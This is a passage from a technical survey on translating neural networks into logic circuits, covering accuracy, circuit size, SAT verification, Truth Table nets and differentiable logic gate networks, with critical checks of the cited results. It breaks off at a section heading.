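Two of the networks deal with gastrointestinal bleeding. Their data set covers 3,012 patients from hospitals around the world, with 27 features each, and the networks predict whether doctors decided that a patient needed immediate hospital treatment. The other two deal with HIV. Their data set has 7,346 records of veterans who have since died, with ten medical measurements each, and the networks predict whether a patient survived six, seven or eight years. The classes are equally common in the test sets, so guessing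 gives 50% accuracy for bleeding and 33.33% for HIV. In each pair, model 1 is smaller than model 2. The bleeding models have 12 and 22 hidden neurons, and the HIV models have 15 and 60.

### Arithmetic built from gates

The direct translation copies each neuron's arithmetic. A multiplier takes an m-bit weight and an m-bit input and gives a 2m-bit product. A 3m-bit adder sums the products, which leaves room for the total to grow. To implement the ReLU, a comparator checks whether the sum is positive, and a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one of two signals) outputs the sum if it is and 0 otherwise. The circuit then drops the surplus fractional bits and clips the result to m bits for the next layer. After the last layer, more comparators pick the class with the highest score.

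HIV model 1 has 165 weights, and its 32-bit circuit has 338,757 AND nodes, or about 2,000 per weight. Shorter number formats give much smaller circuits but can severely reduce accuracy. The table lists the results for the two small networks, whose original accuracies are 83.28% and 63.20%.

| Total bits | Fractional bits | Approximate range | Bleeding model 1 | HIV model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
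| 6 | 4 | −2 to 2 | 50.50% | 33.88% |
| 8 | 6 | −2 to 2 | 50.00% | 33.13% |
| 7 | 3 | −8 to 8 | 70.36% | 35.51% |
| 10 | 6 | −8 to 8 | 64.40% | 34.35% |
| 12 | 8 | −8 to 8 | 63.25% | 36.12% |
| 16 | 10 | −32 to 32 | 83.11% | 51.56% |
| 18 | 10 | −128 to 128 | 83.28% | 62.59% |
| 32 | 16 | −32,768 to 32,768 | 83.28% | 63.20% |

Accuracy depends more on the format's range than on its precision. The 16-bit and 18-bit formats both have ten fractional bits, but the 18-bit format's two extra bits of range raise the HIV network's accuracy from 51.56% to 62.59%. Among the three formats that cover −8 to 8, more fractional bits do not consistently improve accuracy. The lost accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from clipping large values rather than from rounding.

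With enough bits, both small networks keep their accuracy exactly. The HIV result is what one should expect from a circuit that copies the arithmetic closely, although Brudermueller and colleagues call it curious and expect such cases to be rare.

The results for the two larger networks are harder to explain. Bleeding model 2 has an accuracy of 85.93%, but its circuit scores 29.30% at 16, 18 and 32 bits, far below guessing. HIV model 2 falls from 75.58% to 34.97% even at 32 bits. Low precision is unlikely to be the cause, because the bleeding circuit's score stays the same as the number of bits increases. An error in the conversion seems more likely, though Brudermueller and colleagues offer no explanation. They conclude that translating a network into arithmetic generally reduces accuracy, but these two cases only weakly support that.

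### Logic fitted to each neuron

The other two methods fit a block of logic to each neuron's recorded inputs and outputs, without using the weights. The first uses layers of small lookup tables, each of which stores an output bit for every combination of a few input signals. The second uses random forests of two to four decision trees, with 5 to 20 levels of tests.

One of two ways to make a forest output a number is the bitwise version, in which a separate forest predicts each bit. The trees in each forest vote by adding up their probabilities for 0 and 1. The forest for a given bit receives only the bit in the same position of each input. This makes the logic simple but leaves out the carries that addition needs. For example, in binary, 01 + 01 = 10 and 00 + 00 = 00. The left-hand bits of the inputs are 0 in both sums, so a forest that receives only those bits can't output the correct left-hand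 bit for both results, which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

The other version treats the number as a whole, with every possible value as its own class. Comparators perform the tests in each tree, multiplexers pass a value and its probability from the leaves to the root, and the circuit outputs the value from the tree with the highest probability. For bleeding model 1 at seven bits, the best forests of this kind reached 83.28%, compared with 62.91% for the best bitwise forests.

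Whole-number forests don't treat neighbouring values as similar, which is a weakness when there are many possible values. Seven bits allow 128 values, but 18 bits allow 262,144, and the data set has only about 2,400 training patients, so most 18-bit values occur rarely or never. This probably explains why the best forest circuit for bleeding model 1 drops to 77.65% at 18 bits, while the arithmetic circuit improves.

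With very short formats, many of a neuron's outputs round to the same value, and a forest may learn to give that value every time. Brudermueller and colleagues therefore give rarer values more weight in training. Once the forests are ready, the program connects their blocks, adds the final comparison between classes and simplifies the whole circuit as an AIG.

Trees also have an advantage over storing the examples. A 2020 circuit design contest asked entrants to learn 100 Boolean functions from samples. *OPTDTALS* (2024) reports that circuits built to match the training samples exactly were very large and overfitted, so they did poorly on new samples. The contest allowed at most 5,000 AND nodes, and every medical forest circuit that had learned anything exceeded that limit.

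### Accuracy and size

The main comparison uses one short and one long format per network, chosen to suit the arithmetic circuit. Each cell gives the number of AND nodes and the accuracy.

| Network and original accuracy | Bits | Arithmetic | Lookup tables | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding 1, 83.28% | 7 | 14,314; 70.36% | 2,508; 66.56% | 50,684; 83.28% |
| | 18 | 123,389; 83.28% | 25,536; 65.56% | 114,011; 77.65% |
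| Bleeding 2, 85.93% | 6 | 38,414; 52.48% | 13,501; 64.40% | 425,617; 56.29% |
| | 12 | 150,427; 45.20% | 41,867; 50.50% | 214,009; 59.27% |
| HIV 1, 63.20% | 7 | 17,807; 35.51% | 7,473; 33.40% | 95,176; 49.80% |
| | 32 | 338,757; 63.20% | 186,572; 33.40% | 254,579; 38.91% |
| HIV 2, 75.58% | 6 | 106,572; 34.97% | 0; 33.33% | 83,697; 37.69% |
| | 32 | 2,173,117; 34.97% | 389,577; 33.47% | 2,097,694; 39.39% |

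The forest circuits are more accurate than the arithmetic ones in six of eight rows. They have fewer nodes in only four rows, although Brudermueller and colleagues describe them as less complex most of the time. That description fits depth better, since the longest path from input to output is shorter in seven rows. The forest circuit is both smaller and more accurate only for HIV model 2, where its accuracy is below 40% on a three-way choice.

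The text of the paper also misplaces one result. It gives 59.27% for forests and 45.20% for arithmetic on the HIV data, but the tables list these figures under bleeding model 2. Both would beat guessing on the HIV data, where guessing gives 33.33%. Guessing gives 50% on the bleeding data, so arithmetic did worse than guessing there and forests did only moderately better.

Several 32-bit forest circuits for the two HIV models have identical sizes and accuracies, such as 254,579 nodes and 38.91%. One network has four times as many hidden neurons as the other, so some of these figures probably belong to the wrong network.

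The comparison favours the forests in one respect. For each forest entry, Brudermueller and colleagues tried 24 settings three times each and listed the most accurate circuit, apparently as measured on the test patients, while each arithmetic entry comes from a single circuit. The 56.29% accuracy for bleeding model 2 is the best of three runs that averaged 50.33%, so it may be due to chance.

Bleeding model 1 provides the best evidence for using forests. One circuit, left out of the main comparison, uses four trees of depth 5 per neuron. It has 13,654 nodes and an accuracy of 82.12%, which makes it slightly smaller than the seven-bit arithmetic circuit and almost 12 percentage points more accurate. The percentages imply a test set of 604 patients, so this circuit makes only seven more errors than the original network. The arithmetic circuit avoids those extra errors only at 18 bits, with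 nine times as many nodes. Brudermueller and colleagues did not compare their circuits with a forest trained directly on the patient data, which might do as well without any network.

The study reports how much accuracy each circuit preserves, but not how often it agrees with the network. The 50,684-node forest circuit and the original network each misclassify 101 of the 604 patients. If no patient were misclassified by both, the two would disagree on 202 patients, a third of the test set.

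### The cost of a SAT query

Brudermueller and colleagues ran the SAT solver MiniSAT on six circuits to see whether verification is feasible. The solver had to find an input that satisfies each circuit's logic.

| Circuit | AND nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 32 bits | 2,516,251 | 5.2 hours |
| Forests, 8 bits | 912,589 | 6.2 hours |
| Lookup tables, 8 bits | 256,910 | 21 minutes |
| Arithmetic, 8 bits | 210,457 | 76 seconds |
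| Forests, 8 bits | 198,378 | 87 minutes |
| Lookup tables, 8 bits | 56,738 | 81 minutes |

Smaller circuits were not always faster to verify. The smallest took 64 times as long as an arithmetic circuit with almost four times as many nodes. Forest circuits were slow to verify for their size, so replacing arithmetic with forests may make a network harder to verify even when it reduces the number of gates.

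The query was easy, since one can usually find an input that gives a certain class by running the network on a few patients. A doctor might instead want proof that lowering a patient's blood pressure never changes the prediction from "urgent" to "not urgent". That formula would contain two copies of the circuit, one for each blood pressure, and the solver would have to rule out a counterexample among all possible patients. The times in the table give little indication of how long this would take.

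### Leaving out neurons that never change

Some neurons need no translation because their output is always the same. Briscoe, Rague and colleagues (2021), in *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions*, look for these neurons first. They call the target of the translation a Boolean graph, a term that covers both AIGs and decision diagrams. Their method takes 0/1 inputs and treats each neuron as a step function. For a ReLU, any positive output counts as 1, whether it is 0.01 or 50, so the method discards the size of the output, which the medical circuits use most of their gates to represent.

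To test whether a neuron is constant, the program computes its largest possible sum, which is the bias plus all positive weights, and its smallest, which is the bias plus all negative weights. The neuron always outputs 1 if the smallest sum is at least 0, and always outputs 0 if the largest is below 0. The A, B, C neuron from the earlier sections has a smallest sum of −1.57 and a largest of 1.58, so it isn't constant. Each extreme occurs for some setting of the inputs, so the test finds every step neuron that is constant over all settings. It takes time proportional to the number of weights. Replacing such a neuron with its constant leaves the step network's function unchanged.

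A second version of the test, which allows fractional values, treats a sigmoid neuron as constant if its outputs at the two extremes differ by no more than a chosen limit of at most 0.5. The program then replaces the neuron with the sigmoid of its average sum, which is the bias plus half the sum of the weights. A neuron that always outputs about 0.6 thus stays at about 0.6, whereas a step function would turn it into 1.

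Once the program identifies a constant neuron, it can add that neuron's contribution to the biases in the next layer, which may make more neurons constant. Briscoe and colleagues give an example with a bias of −1 and two constant inputs, 0.7 with weight 3.2 and 0.5 with weight 1. The new bias is −1 + 0.7 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.74.

Suppose this neuron also has an input that varies between 0 and 1, with weight −1.2.

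| | Smallest sum | Largest sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the constants | −1 − 1.2 = −2.2 | −1 + 3.2 + 1 = 3.2 | not constant |
| After using the constants | 1.74 − 1.2 = 0.54 | 1.74 | always 1 as a step neuron |

With a sigmoid activation, the neuron outputs between 0.63 and 0.85. The difference of 0.22 is within a limit of 0.5, so the program replaces the neuron with a constant, the sigmoid of 1.14 (about 0.76), and adds this value to the biases of the following layer. If no other neuron uses the varying input, the program can also skip the neuron that produces it.

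The replacement can be much less accurate than Briscoe and colleagues state. They put the largest gap between the chosen constant and the neuron's true average output at about 0.001. But a sigmoid neuron with a bias of 0 and a single weight of 10 outputs either 0.5 or almost 1, a difference that just meets the limit of 0.5. Its average output is 0.75, and the method replaces it with the sigmoid of 5, which is 0.993. With a lower limit, the method avoids such errors but finds fewer constant neurons.

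### Forward or backward through the network

Briscoe and colleagues compare two orders for translating the remaining neurons. A forward traversal starts at the inputs and translates every neuron, layer by layer. When it reaches a layer, the logic of the previous layer is already available and may rule out some combinations of signals. For example, if two neurons always give the same output, a later neuron that outputs 1 only when they differ must always output 0. But finding such relations takes work, and the available methods for compiling single neurons can't use them. A program that simplifies the finished circuit can remove the same unnecessary logic.

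A reverse traversal first makes a quick forward pass to find constants. It then translates the output neuron and identifies which neurons in the previous layer the resulting logic uses. It translates only those and continues backwards in the same way, skipping neurons that don't affect the result. The digit network that Shi and colleagues compiled had one such neuron in its second layer.

Briscoe and colleagues compare the two orders on an example in which the forward traversal processes 15 weights and the reverse traversal only three. The output neuron in this example is constant, so the reverse traversal can stop at once. This is the best possible case, but a network that always gives the same answer is useless as a classifier.

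Briscoe and colleagues use complexity arguments to support the method in general. The time needed to compile a neuron exactly can double with every two inputs, so removing ten constant inputs can make the worst case about 32 times faster. They do not report running times, circuit sizes or how many neurons are constant in trained networks, and they leave the average gain to future work. Their recommendation to combine the real-valued test with the reverse traversal is plausible, but they have not measured its benefit.

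### What a person can read

Brudermueller and colleagues print the full logic of one neuron to show what a readable report might look like. The neuron takes systolic blood pressure, haemoglobin, urea and creatinine, each scaled and rounded to four bits, two of them fractional. Its AIG has 134 nodes, each with its own line in the report. The first node checks whether the two lowest bits of the blood pressure are both 1, and the second whether they are both 0. The third combines these results to find out whether the two bits differ, which is one small step in a subtraction. Tracing all 134 nodes shows that they compute a single formula:

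```
output = max(0, −0.25 × systolic − 0.5 × haemoglobin),
         rounded down to a multiple of 0.25
```

The neuron's output rises when blood pressure and haemoglobin are low, which makes sense for a patient who is losing blood. A reader can see this in the formula within seconds, but would need hours to work it out from the logic gates the neuron was translated into.

The report also states that the output doesn't depend on urea or creatinine. Brudermueller and colleagues suggest that such findings can help researchers improve their data sets. In this format, however, every weight between −0.25 and 0.25 is rounded to 0, so the original neuron's output may well depend on both measurements even though the rounded neuron's doesn't.

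A graph of 100,000 nodes is about 750 times as large as this example. A person can still use a program to find out which inputs the graph ignores, follow the signals for one patient or query a SAT solver about it. Reading all of it at one node per second would take about 28 hours, and few of the nodes would mean anything on their own. HIV model 1 has only 183 weights and biases, which fit on a page, but they don't explain its decisions either.

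The forests are easier to read before the program turns them into gates. In bleeding model 1, each of the 14 neurons has a forest of four trees of depth 5, so the forests together have at most 1,792 leaves. The trees in the first layer test medical values, but those in later layers test the outputs of hidden neurons, which have no medical names.

Briscoe and colleagues illustrate their approach with a much smaller graph, a decision diagram that classifies a tumour as benign or cancerous from four yes/no inputs: marginal adhesion, clump thickness, bare nuclei and uniformity of cell shape. A doctor could follow it, since an OBDD with four inputs never needs more than nine test nodes and the full truth table has only 16 rows. But it is readable mainly because someone had already reduced each tumour to four bits. Briscoe and colleagues do not report the diagram's accuracy or how often it agrees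 with the network, and they did not test it with doctors.

Briscoe had already encountered the problem of size in a master's thesis, *Comprehending Neural Networks via Translation to And-Inverter Graphs*. Small networks consistently produced AIGs with perfect accuracy, but the AIGs of large networks contained noise from memorised details. Using only each neuron's most important weights made the graphs more concise, though Briscoe concedes that they were still not always as comprehensible as one would like. Briscoe later switched from AIGs to OBDDs.

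Rules can be shorter if they only have to approximate the network. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, fitted a decision tree to the predictions of a breast cancer network with 30 numerical inputs and turned it into 14 rules. They then ranked the rules by Shapley score and kept the top four. These four rules, with six conditions each on average, were 92% accurate, compared with 89% for all 14 and 94% for the network. For a diabetes network that was 77% accurate, eight rules reached 73%.

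A doctor can read four rules and check them against medical knowledge. But Alsowail and colleagues stress that the tree is a surrogate that does not represent the network exactly. They define a measure of agreement between the two but do not report its value in their results. Given only their accuracies, the four rules and the breast cancer network could disagree on 2% to 14% of patients.

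## Networks trained so that they convert without loss

Brudermueller and colleagues converted their medical networks after training, and most of the resulting circuits were less accurate than the networks. Truth Table nets and logic gate networks are designed before training to convert without loss. Every signal between parts of the network is a bit, and each part reads so few bits that a program can write out its whole truth table. These designs make conversion easier by limiting the number of inputs to each part, whereas BNNs restrict the weights.

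### Listing a filter's truth table

*A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Truth Table net, a convolutional network, like the digit classifiers of Shi and colleagues. Each filter reads at most 16 bits and outputs one bit.

In one example, a filter takes four bits with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5 and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above 0. Its truth table has 2⁴ = 16 rows, one for each combination of bits. The grid below shows the sum for each combination, followed by the output.

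| x₀, x₁ | x₂, x₃ = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | −5 → 0 | 3 → 1 | −2 → 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 → 0 | −6 → 0 | 2 → 1 | −3 → 0 |
| 1, 0 | 10 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 13 → 1 | 8 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | 9 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 12 → 1 | 7 → 1 |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying truth tables, reduces this table to x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃). The formula omits x₁ because its weight of −1 is too small to change any output.

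Finding the shortest formula is a hard problem, so Benamira and colleagues limit each filter to 16 input bits, which gives a truth table of 65,536 rows. A filter that covers five positions in each of four channels (parallel versions of the signal) reads 20 bits and needs 1,048,576 rows. If the designer splits the channels into two groups, each filter reads 10 bits and needs only 1,024 rows.

A filter that only adds up weighted bits learns too little for tasks such as image classification, so each filter in a Truth Table net is a small network. One layer turns the bits into several real numbers, a smooth activation function transforms them, a second layer combines them, and a step function outputs a bit. The program translates the whole filter at once, so the fractions inside it don't make the conversion less exact.

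A Truth Table net uses step functions during training. A step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use that slope to adjust the weights. The training program therefore computes outputs with the step but substitutes a nonzero slope when it adjusts the weights, a method called a straight-through estimator. Unlike the sigmoid networks of Shi and colleagues, a Truth Table net needs no change of activations after training, so its truth tables match the trained and tested network.

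### From truth tables to rules

A filter's formula becomes a set of rules when a program fills in the names of the features at each position. Suppose the input consists of six yes/no features: over 34, male, went to university, married, born in the US and born in France. The example filter moves two features at a time, so it covers the first four and then the last four. This gives two rules:

- over 34, or went to university and is not married
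- went to university, or was born in the US and not in France

The second rule is longer than necessary because nobody is born in two countries. At this position, the four rows in which x₂ and x₃ are both 1 are don't-cares, so the algorithm can shorten the rule to "went to university or was born in the US".

Each true rule adds a weight to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the higher score rather than combining the rules into one formula. Benamira and colleagues show such a model for Adult, a data set on whether people in the US earned more than $50,000 in 1994. One of its rules is true for anyone with more than 11 years of education or with investment gains or losses above certain amounts. The network and its rules give the same answers and are 83.6% accurate. After people changed some rules and added one by hand, accuracy rose to 84.6%, close to the 84.4% of a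 decision tree of depth 10 and the 85.1% of a random forest. The edited rules no longer match the trained network, but this does not matter if they replace it.

The same group developed this use further in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023). Their method, TT-rules, lowers the limit to nine bits per filter, so each truth table has at most 512 rows. Extracting the rules and applying the don't-cares does not change the answer for any possible input, so the rules are as accurate as the network. A further step reduces the number of rules by comparing their truth tables and removing redundancy, but it can change answers. The main accuracy comparison with other methods used large models without this step, and TT-rules did about as well as ordinary deep networks on two of five data sets.

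The number of rules grows with the data. On two DNA datasets, TT-rules reduced about 20,000 features to 1,000 rules and about 23,000 features to 9,000. A biologist could look up which rules mention a given gene, but could hardly follow how 9,000 weighted votes add up.

### Size, accuracy and verified accuracy

Benamira and colleagues compared their networks with the logic gate networks described below. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

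| Data set | Truth Table net | Gates | Logic gate network | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.3% | 1,475 | 84.8% | 1,280 |
| Breast cancer | 77.6% | 71 | 76.1% | 640 |
| MNIST | 98.02% | 360,000 | 98.47% | 384,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.20% | 6.0 billion | 62.14% | 5.1 million |

The networks for the first two data sets are small partly because of don't-cares. Without them, the Adult network would have 2,156 gates and the breast cancer network 123, and accuracy would be no higher. Benamira and colleagues state that their model beats the logic gate network on accuracy and size for these data sets, but on Adult their model has 195 more gates than that network.

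The CIFAR-10 network is exact but very large. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a Truth Table net reached 41.1% accuracy, but only by using real-valued weights in its first and last layers, so part of that network is not Boolean logic.

For verification, Benamira and colleagues measured the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change that moves each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than a fixed amount. They compared their network with the BNNs of Jia and Rinard.

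| Data set and permitted change | Truth Table net: accuracy | Verified | BNN: accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 97.46% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 96.36% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 35.00% | 22.55% |

Truth Table nets did better than the BNN for small changes and worse for large ones. No query timed out, and verifying an MNIST image took 0.012 seconds for the smaller change, compared with 0.11 seconds for the BNN. Jia and Rinard needed a specially built solver, whereas Benamira and colleagues used an existing one. Benamira and colleagues also report that their verification was more than a thousand times as fast as α-β-CROWN, the winner of a 2021 verification competition. α-β-CROWN was checking ordinary ReLU networks, so the speedup reflects differences between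 the networks as well as the verifiers.

The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests were at most 49% accurate. The verification results do not include the 70.2% accurate network, which has billions of gates.

### Nodes that learn which gate to be

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) reduced each node to a single logic gate with two inputs. A truth table for two inputs has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR, XOR (true if exactly one input is 1), gates that copy one input and gates with a constant output. In the original design, the wiring is random and fixed, so training only determines which gate each node becomes.

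The last layer is divided into one group of nodes per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most 1s. Since a processor executes logic gates directly, such a network can classify more than a million MNIST images per second on a single core.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) names two reasons why gradient descent cannot train such a network directly: a gate accepts only 0s and 1s, and the choice of a gate is all or nothing. Training therefore uses a relaxed version that removes both obstacles. It treats the inputs a and b as independent probabilities of being 1 and replaces each gate with the probability that its output is 1:

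```
a AND b   becomes   a × b
a OR b    becomes   a + b − a × b
a XOR b   becomes   a + b − 2 × a × b
```

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, these formulas give the same outputs as the gates. Each node also has 16 adjustable numbers, which a function called softmax turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The node's output is the average of all 16 gates, weighted by these shares, so gradient descent can shift the shares gradually. After training, the program keeps only the gate with the largest share at each node.

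### What fixing the gates costs

Discarding the other gates can change what a node computes. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of a node with shares of 0.4 for copying a, 0.3 for copying b and 0.3 for OR.

| a | b | Copy a | Copy b | OR | Weighted average | After fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
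| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average behaves most like OR, but "copy a" has the largest share, so the fixed node outputs 0 when only b is 1, although the relaxed node's output was closer to 1.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that fixing the gates can lower accuracy by 3% and that almost half of the network goes unused. The loss was small on MNIST and similar data sets, so they concentrated on CIFAR-10. At each training step, they add random noise to the 16 numbers and compute the output with only the winning gate, but still use the weighted average for the adjustments. The network therefore uses single gates during training, as it will when it later runs. This reduced the accuracy gap by 98% and made training up to 4.5 times as fast.

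*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that the problem can persist even when every node strongly favours one gate. Suppose that 1,000 nodes each have a share of 99% for "always 0" and 1% for "always 1", and that the best prediction requires their outputs to add up to 10. The relaxed outputs are 0.01 each, so they add up to 10. When each node is fixed to its favoured gate, every output is 0 and so is the sum, although setting any ten nodes to "always 1" would have given exactly 10.

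This is a constructed case, but Gerlach's experiments also support fixing gates before training ends. For one CIFAR-10 network, fixing them only at the end gave 64.6% accuracy. Fixing them all at once after two thirds of the training steps gave 66.4%, and a more elaborate method based on each node's effect on the task gave 66.3%. Training for a while with fixed gates seems to matter more than the order in which they are fixed.

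The gap is between the circuit and the relaxed network, which is used only for training. Developers can measure the finished circuit's accuracy and use the circuit itself, so any proof about its gates applies to the classifier in use, even if fixing the choice of gates reduced accuracy somewhat.

### A proof about pairs of people

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this to prove fairness and robustness for all possible inputs. Narodytska and colleagues had used a SAT solver to check whether a BNN misclassifies any image near a given one. A claim that gender never affects a decision instead covers every pair of people who differ only in gender, so the formula must contain two copies of the network.

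Suppose input C of the three-input neuron from the earlier sections records a sensitive attribute. The two copies of the neuron share A and B, but C is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and a further condition requires their outputs to differ. The solver finds A = 1 and B = 0, for which the neuron outputs 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1. The neuron is therefore unfair under the definition. If the solver had found no such values, the neuron would have been fair for everyone.

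Few useful classifiers would pass so strict a test, because a borderline decision can change with almost any feature. Kresse and colleagues therefore test only decisions made with enough confidence. They define confidence as the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If 90 gates vote for one class and 30 for the other, the confidence is 90/120 = 0.75. For a threshold κ, the condition is:

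```
for all inputs x and x′:
    if x and x′ are similar and the confidence for x is above κ,
    then x and x′ get the same class
```

For fairness, two inputs x and x′ are similar if they differ in the sensitive attribute and agree in everything else. For robustness, they are similar if their categorical features agree and each numerical feature differs by at most ε steps of its thermometer code.

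The formula given to the solver, Kissat, describes a violation of this condition. It requires both inputs to be valid one-hot and thermometer codes, and it describes the gates of both copies. To compare votes, it passes each class's output bits through a sorting network, whose gates move all the 1s to the front, so 0110 becomes 1100. One class has more votes than another if its sorted bits have a 1 in some position where the other's have a 0. The formula also requires a confidence above κ for x and different classes for x and x′. If Kissat shows that the formula has no solution, the condition holds for every pair.

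Kresse and colleagues repeated this for different values of κ, halving the range each time until they knew the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05. They also checked whether any valid input reaches that confidence, because a network that never reaches it would otherwise pass automatically.

### What the solver could prove

The tests covered five data sets that are common in research on fairness.

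| Data set | People | Features | Classes | Fairness proofs within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | up to 100 gates per layer, with one exception at 150 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | all sizes |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | all sizes |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | all sizes |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | all sizes |

Kresse and colleagues trained five three-layer networks of each size, from 50 to 300 gates per layer, using different random starting points. For gender and ethnicity, the solver found a safe threshold for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. On those, it exceeded the eight-hour limit in every case except gender on one network with 150 gates per layer. In all the successful cases, some valid input reached the threshold, so the proofs were not vacuous. One of the smallest German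 Credit networks was fair with respect to age at any level of confidence.

German Credit has the fewest people but was the hardest to verify. The solver works only with the gates and the possible inputs, so the number of people doesn't affect it, and this data set has the most features. For Adult, enlarging the last layer increased the solving time substantially, because more output gates allow more levels of confidence. Enlarging only the earlier layers added little time, but it also improved accuracy less. With 300 gates in the last layer and 150 in each earlier layer, the Adult networks were 83.4% accurate, compared with 82.6% for 150 gates in the last layer and 300 in each earlier layer.

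These accuracies are close to those of the Truth Table nets and random forests on similar data. Kresse and colleagues also found that even their smallest networks were at least as accurate as the ordinary networks in an earlier verification study, except on COMPAS, where their networks needed more than 100 gates per layer to match them. For tables with a few features, a provable network therefore seems to lose little accuracy.

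The guarantee is narrower than the word "fairness" suggests. Decisions below the threshold may still depend on gender or ethnicity, and these are the close cases, where a small bias is most likely to decide the outcome. The comparison also holds all other features constant, so if ethnicity correlates with occupation, for example, the network can treat ethnic groups differently based on occupation and still pass.

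The robustness results vary more. For Adult, when each number could change by four or five steps, the solver found a threshold that no valid input reaches, so the proof does not apply to any actual decision. With five income brackets, some networks had inputs that reached the threshold.

The largest of these networks has 900 gates, while the MNIST networks in the earlier comparison have hundreds of thousands. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image data to future work.

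### Fewer gates for the same accuracy

Random wiring wastes gates, since a node with only two inputs is useless if they are the wrong ones. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets training choose the inputs as well as the gates. Each node still averages 16 candidates, but each candidate now has its own gate and its own pair of inputs. When one candidate's share reaches at least 95%, the program replaces the other 15 with new random ones. If no candidate has a share above 40%, it replaces all 16. After training, often more than 90% of the nodes have one clearly dominant candidate.

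Wang and colleagues also simplify the filters. The earlier convolutional design used a tree of gates for each filter, and a tree with d levels needs 2ᵈ − 1 gates at every position. Because their method can search for good inputs to each node, one gate per filter is enough. They also fix the gates one layer at a time, so that later layers can adapt to the fixed ones. The gate counts in the table exclude unused gates and gates that only copy or invert a signal.

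| Data set | Network | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Earlier design, large | 99.33% | 6.20 million |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, small | 99.31% | 130,000 |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, medium | 99.38% | 251,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier design, medium | 71.37% | 3.66 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues, medium | 70.22% | 319,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues, large | 72.56% | 1.08 million |

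Wang and colleagues claim higher accuracy with up to 47 times fewer gates. They get the 47-fold reduction with the small MNIST network, which is 0.02 percentage points less accurate than the network it replaces. The medium network is more accurate and has about 25 times fewer gates. The reduction is even larger on CIFAR-10, where the Truth Table net needed about 19,000 times as many gates for the same 70.2% accuracy.

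A graph of 130,000 gates is still far too large to read. The same circuit would have more nodes as an AIG, because a single gate here can compute an XOR, which takes three AND nodes in an AIG.

### A margin that forces simple gates

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, simplify ordinary neurons with a step activation by requiring a wide margin. All signals are −1 or +1, and the squares of a neuron's m weights must add up to m. For every training example, the weighted sum must be at least √(m/σ) away from 0, for a σ chosen in advance. A neuron with many small weights cannot satisfy this condition, because on some inputs its weighted inputs nearly cancel out.

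If the training data contain every combination of the relevant inputs, a neuron with σ = 3 can only copy one input or take the majority of three, with or without inverting them. The A, B, C neuron, for example, outputs the majority of A, B and NOT C. If one of the three inputs is constant, the majority becomes an AND or an OR. Gradient descent is poorly suited to such strict conditions, so Elser and Lal use an algorithm that searches for weights and signals that satisfy all the conditions at once.

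One test problem was to multiply two 2-bit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 3 × 3. The network had three layers of four neurons and learned from all 16 products. It found a circuit with eight ANDs and one OR, while its other three neurons only copied a signal. An exhaustive search showed that the smallest possible circuit has eight gates. For the factors a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ and the product p₃p₂p₁p₀, one such circuit is:

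```
p0 = a0 AND b0
m  = a1 AND b1
u  = a1 AND b0
v  = a0 AND b1
p3 = p0 AND m
p2 = m AND (NOT p0)
t  = u OR v
p1 = t AND (NOT p3)
```

This circuit would also fit into three layers of four neurons, with four of the twelve neurons copying signals, so the layout did not require the ninth gate. The algorithm searches for any circuit that meets the conditions, without minimizing the number of gates. Still, nine gates are few enough to read, and one can see from the circuit, for example, that a product is odd only if both factors are.

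A harder test used data from random five-layer circuits that turn 32 input bits into 32 output bits. With more than 256 examples, out of about four billion possible inputs, accuracy on new inputs appeared to be approaching 100%. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent on the same examples showed no sign of reaching that accuracy.

A small circuit had produced the data in these tests, but this may not be true of photographs or handwriting. When Elser and Lal trained a network to generate 1,024 images of handwritten 4s from 16 patterns, the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions. The network reproduced 81.0% of the pixels, while a simple clustering method reproduced 82.6%.

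### Turning the circuit back into a neural network

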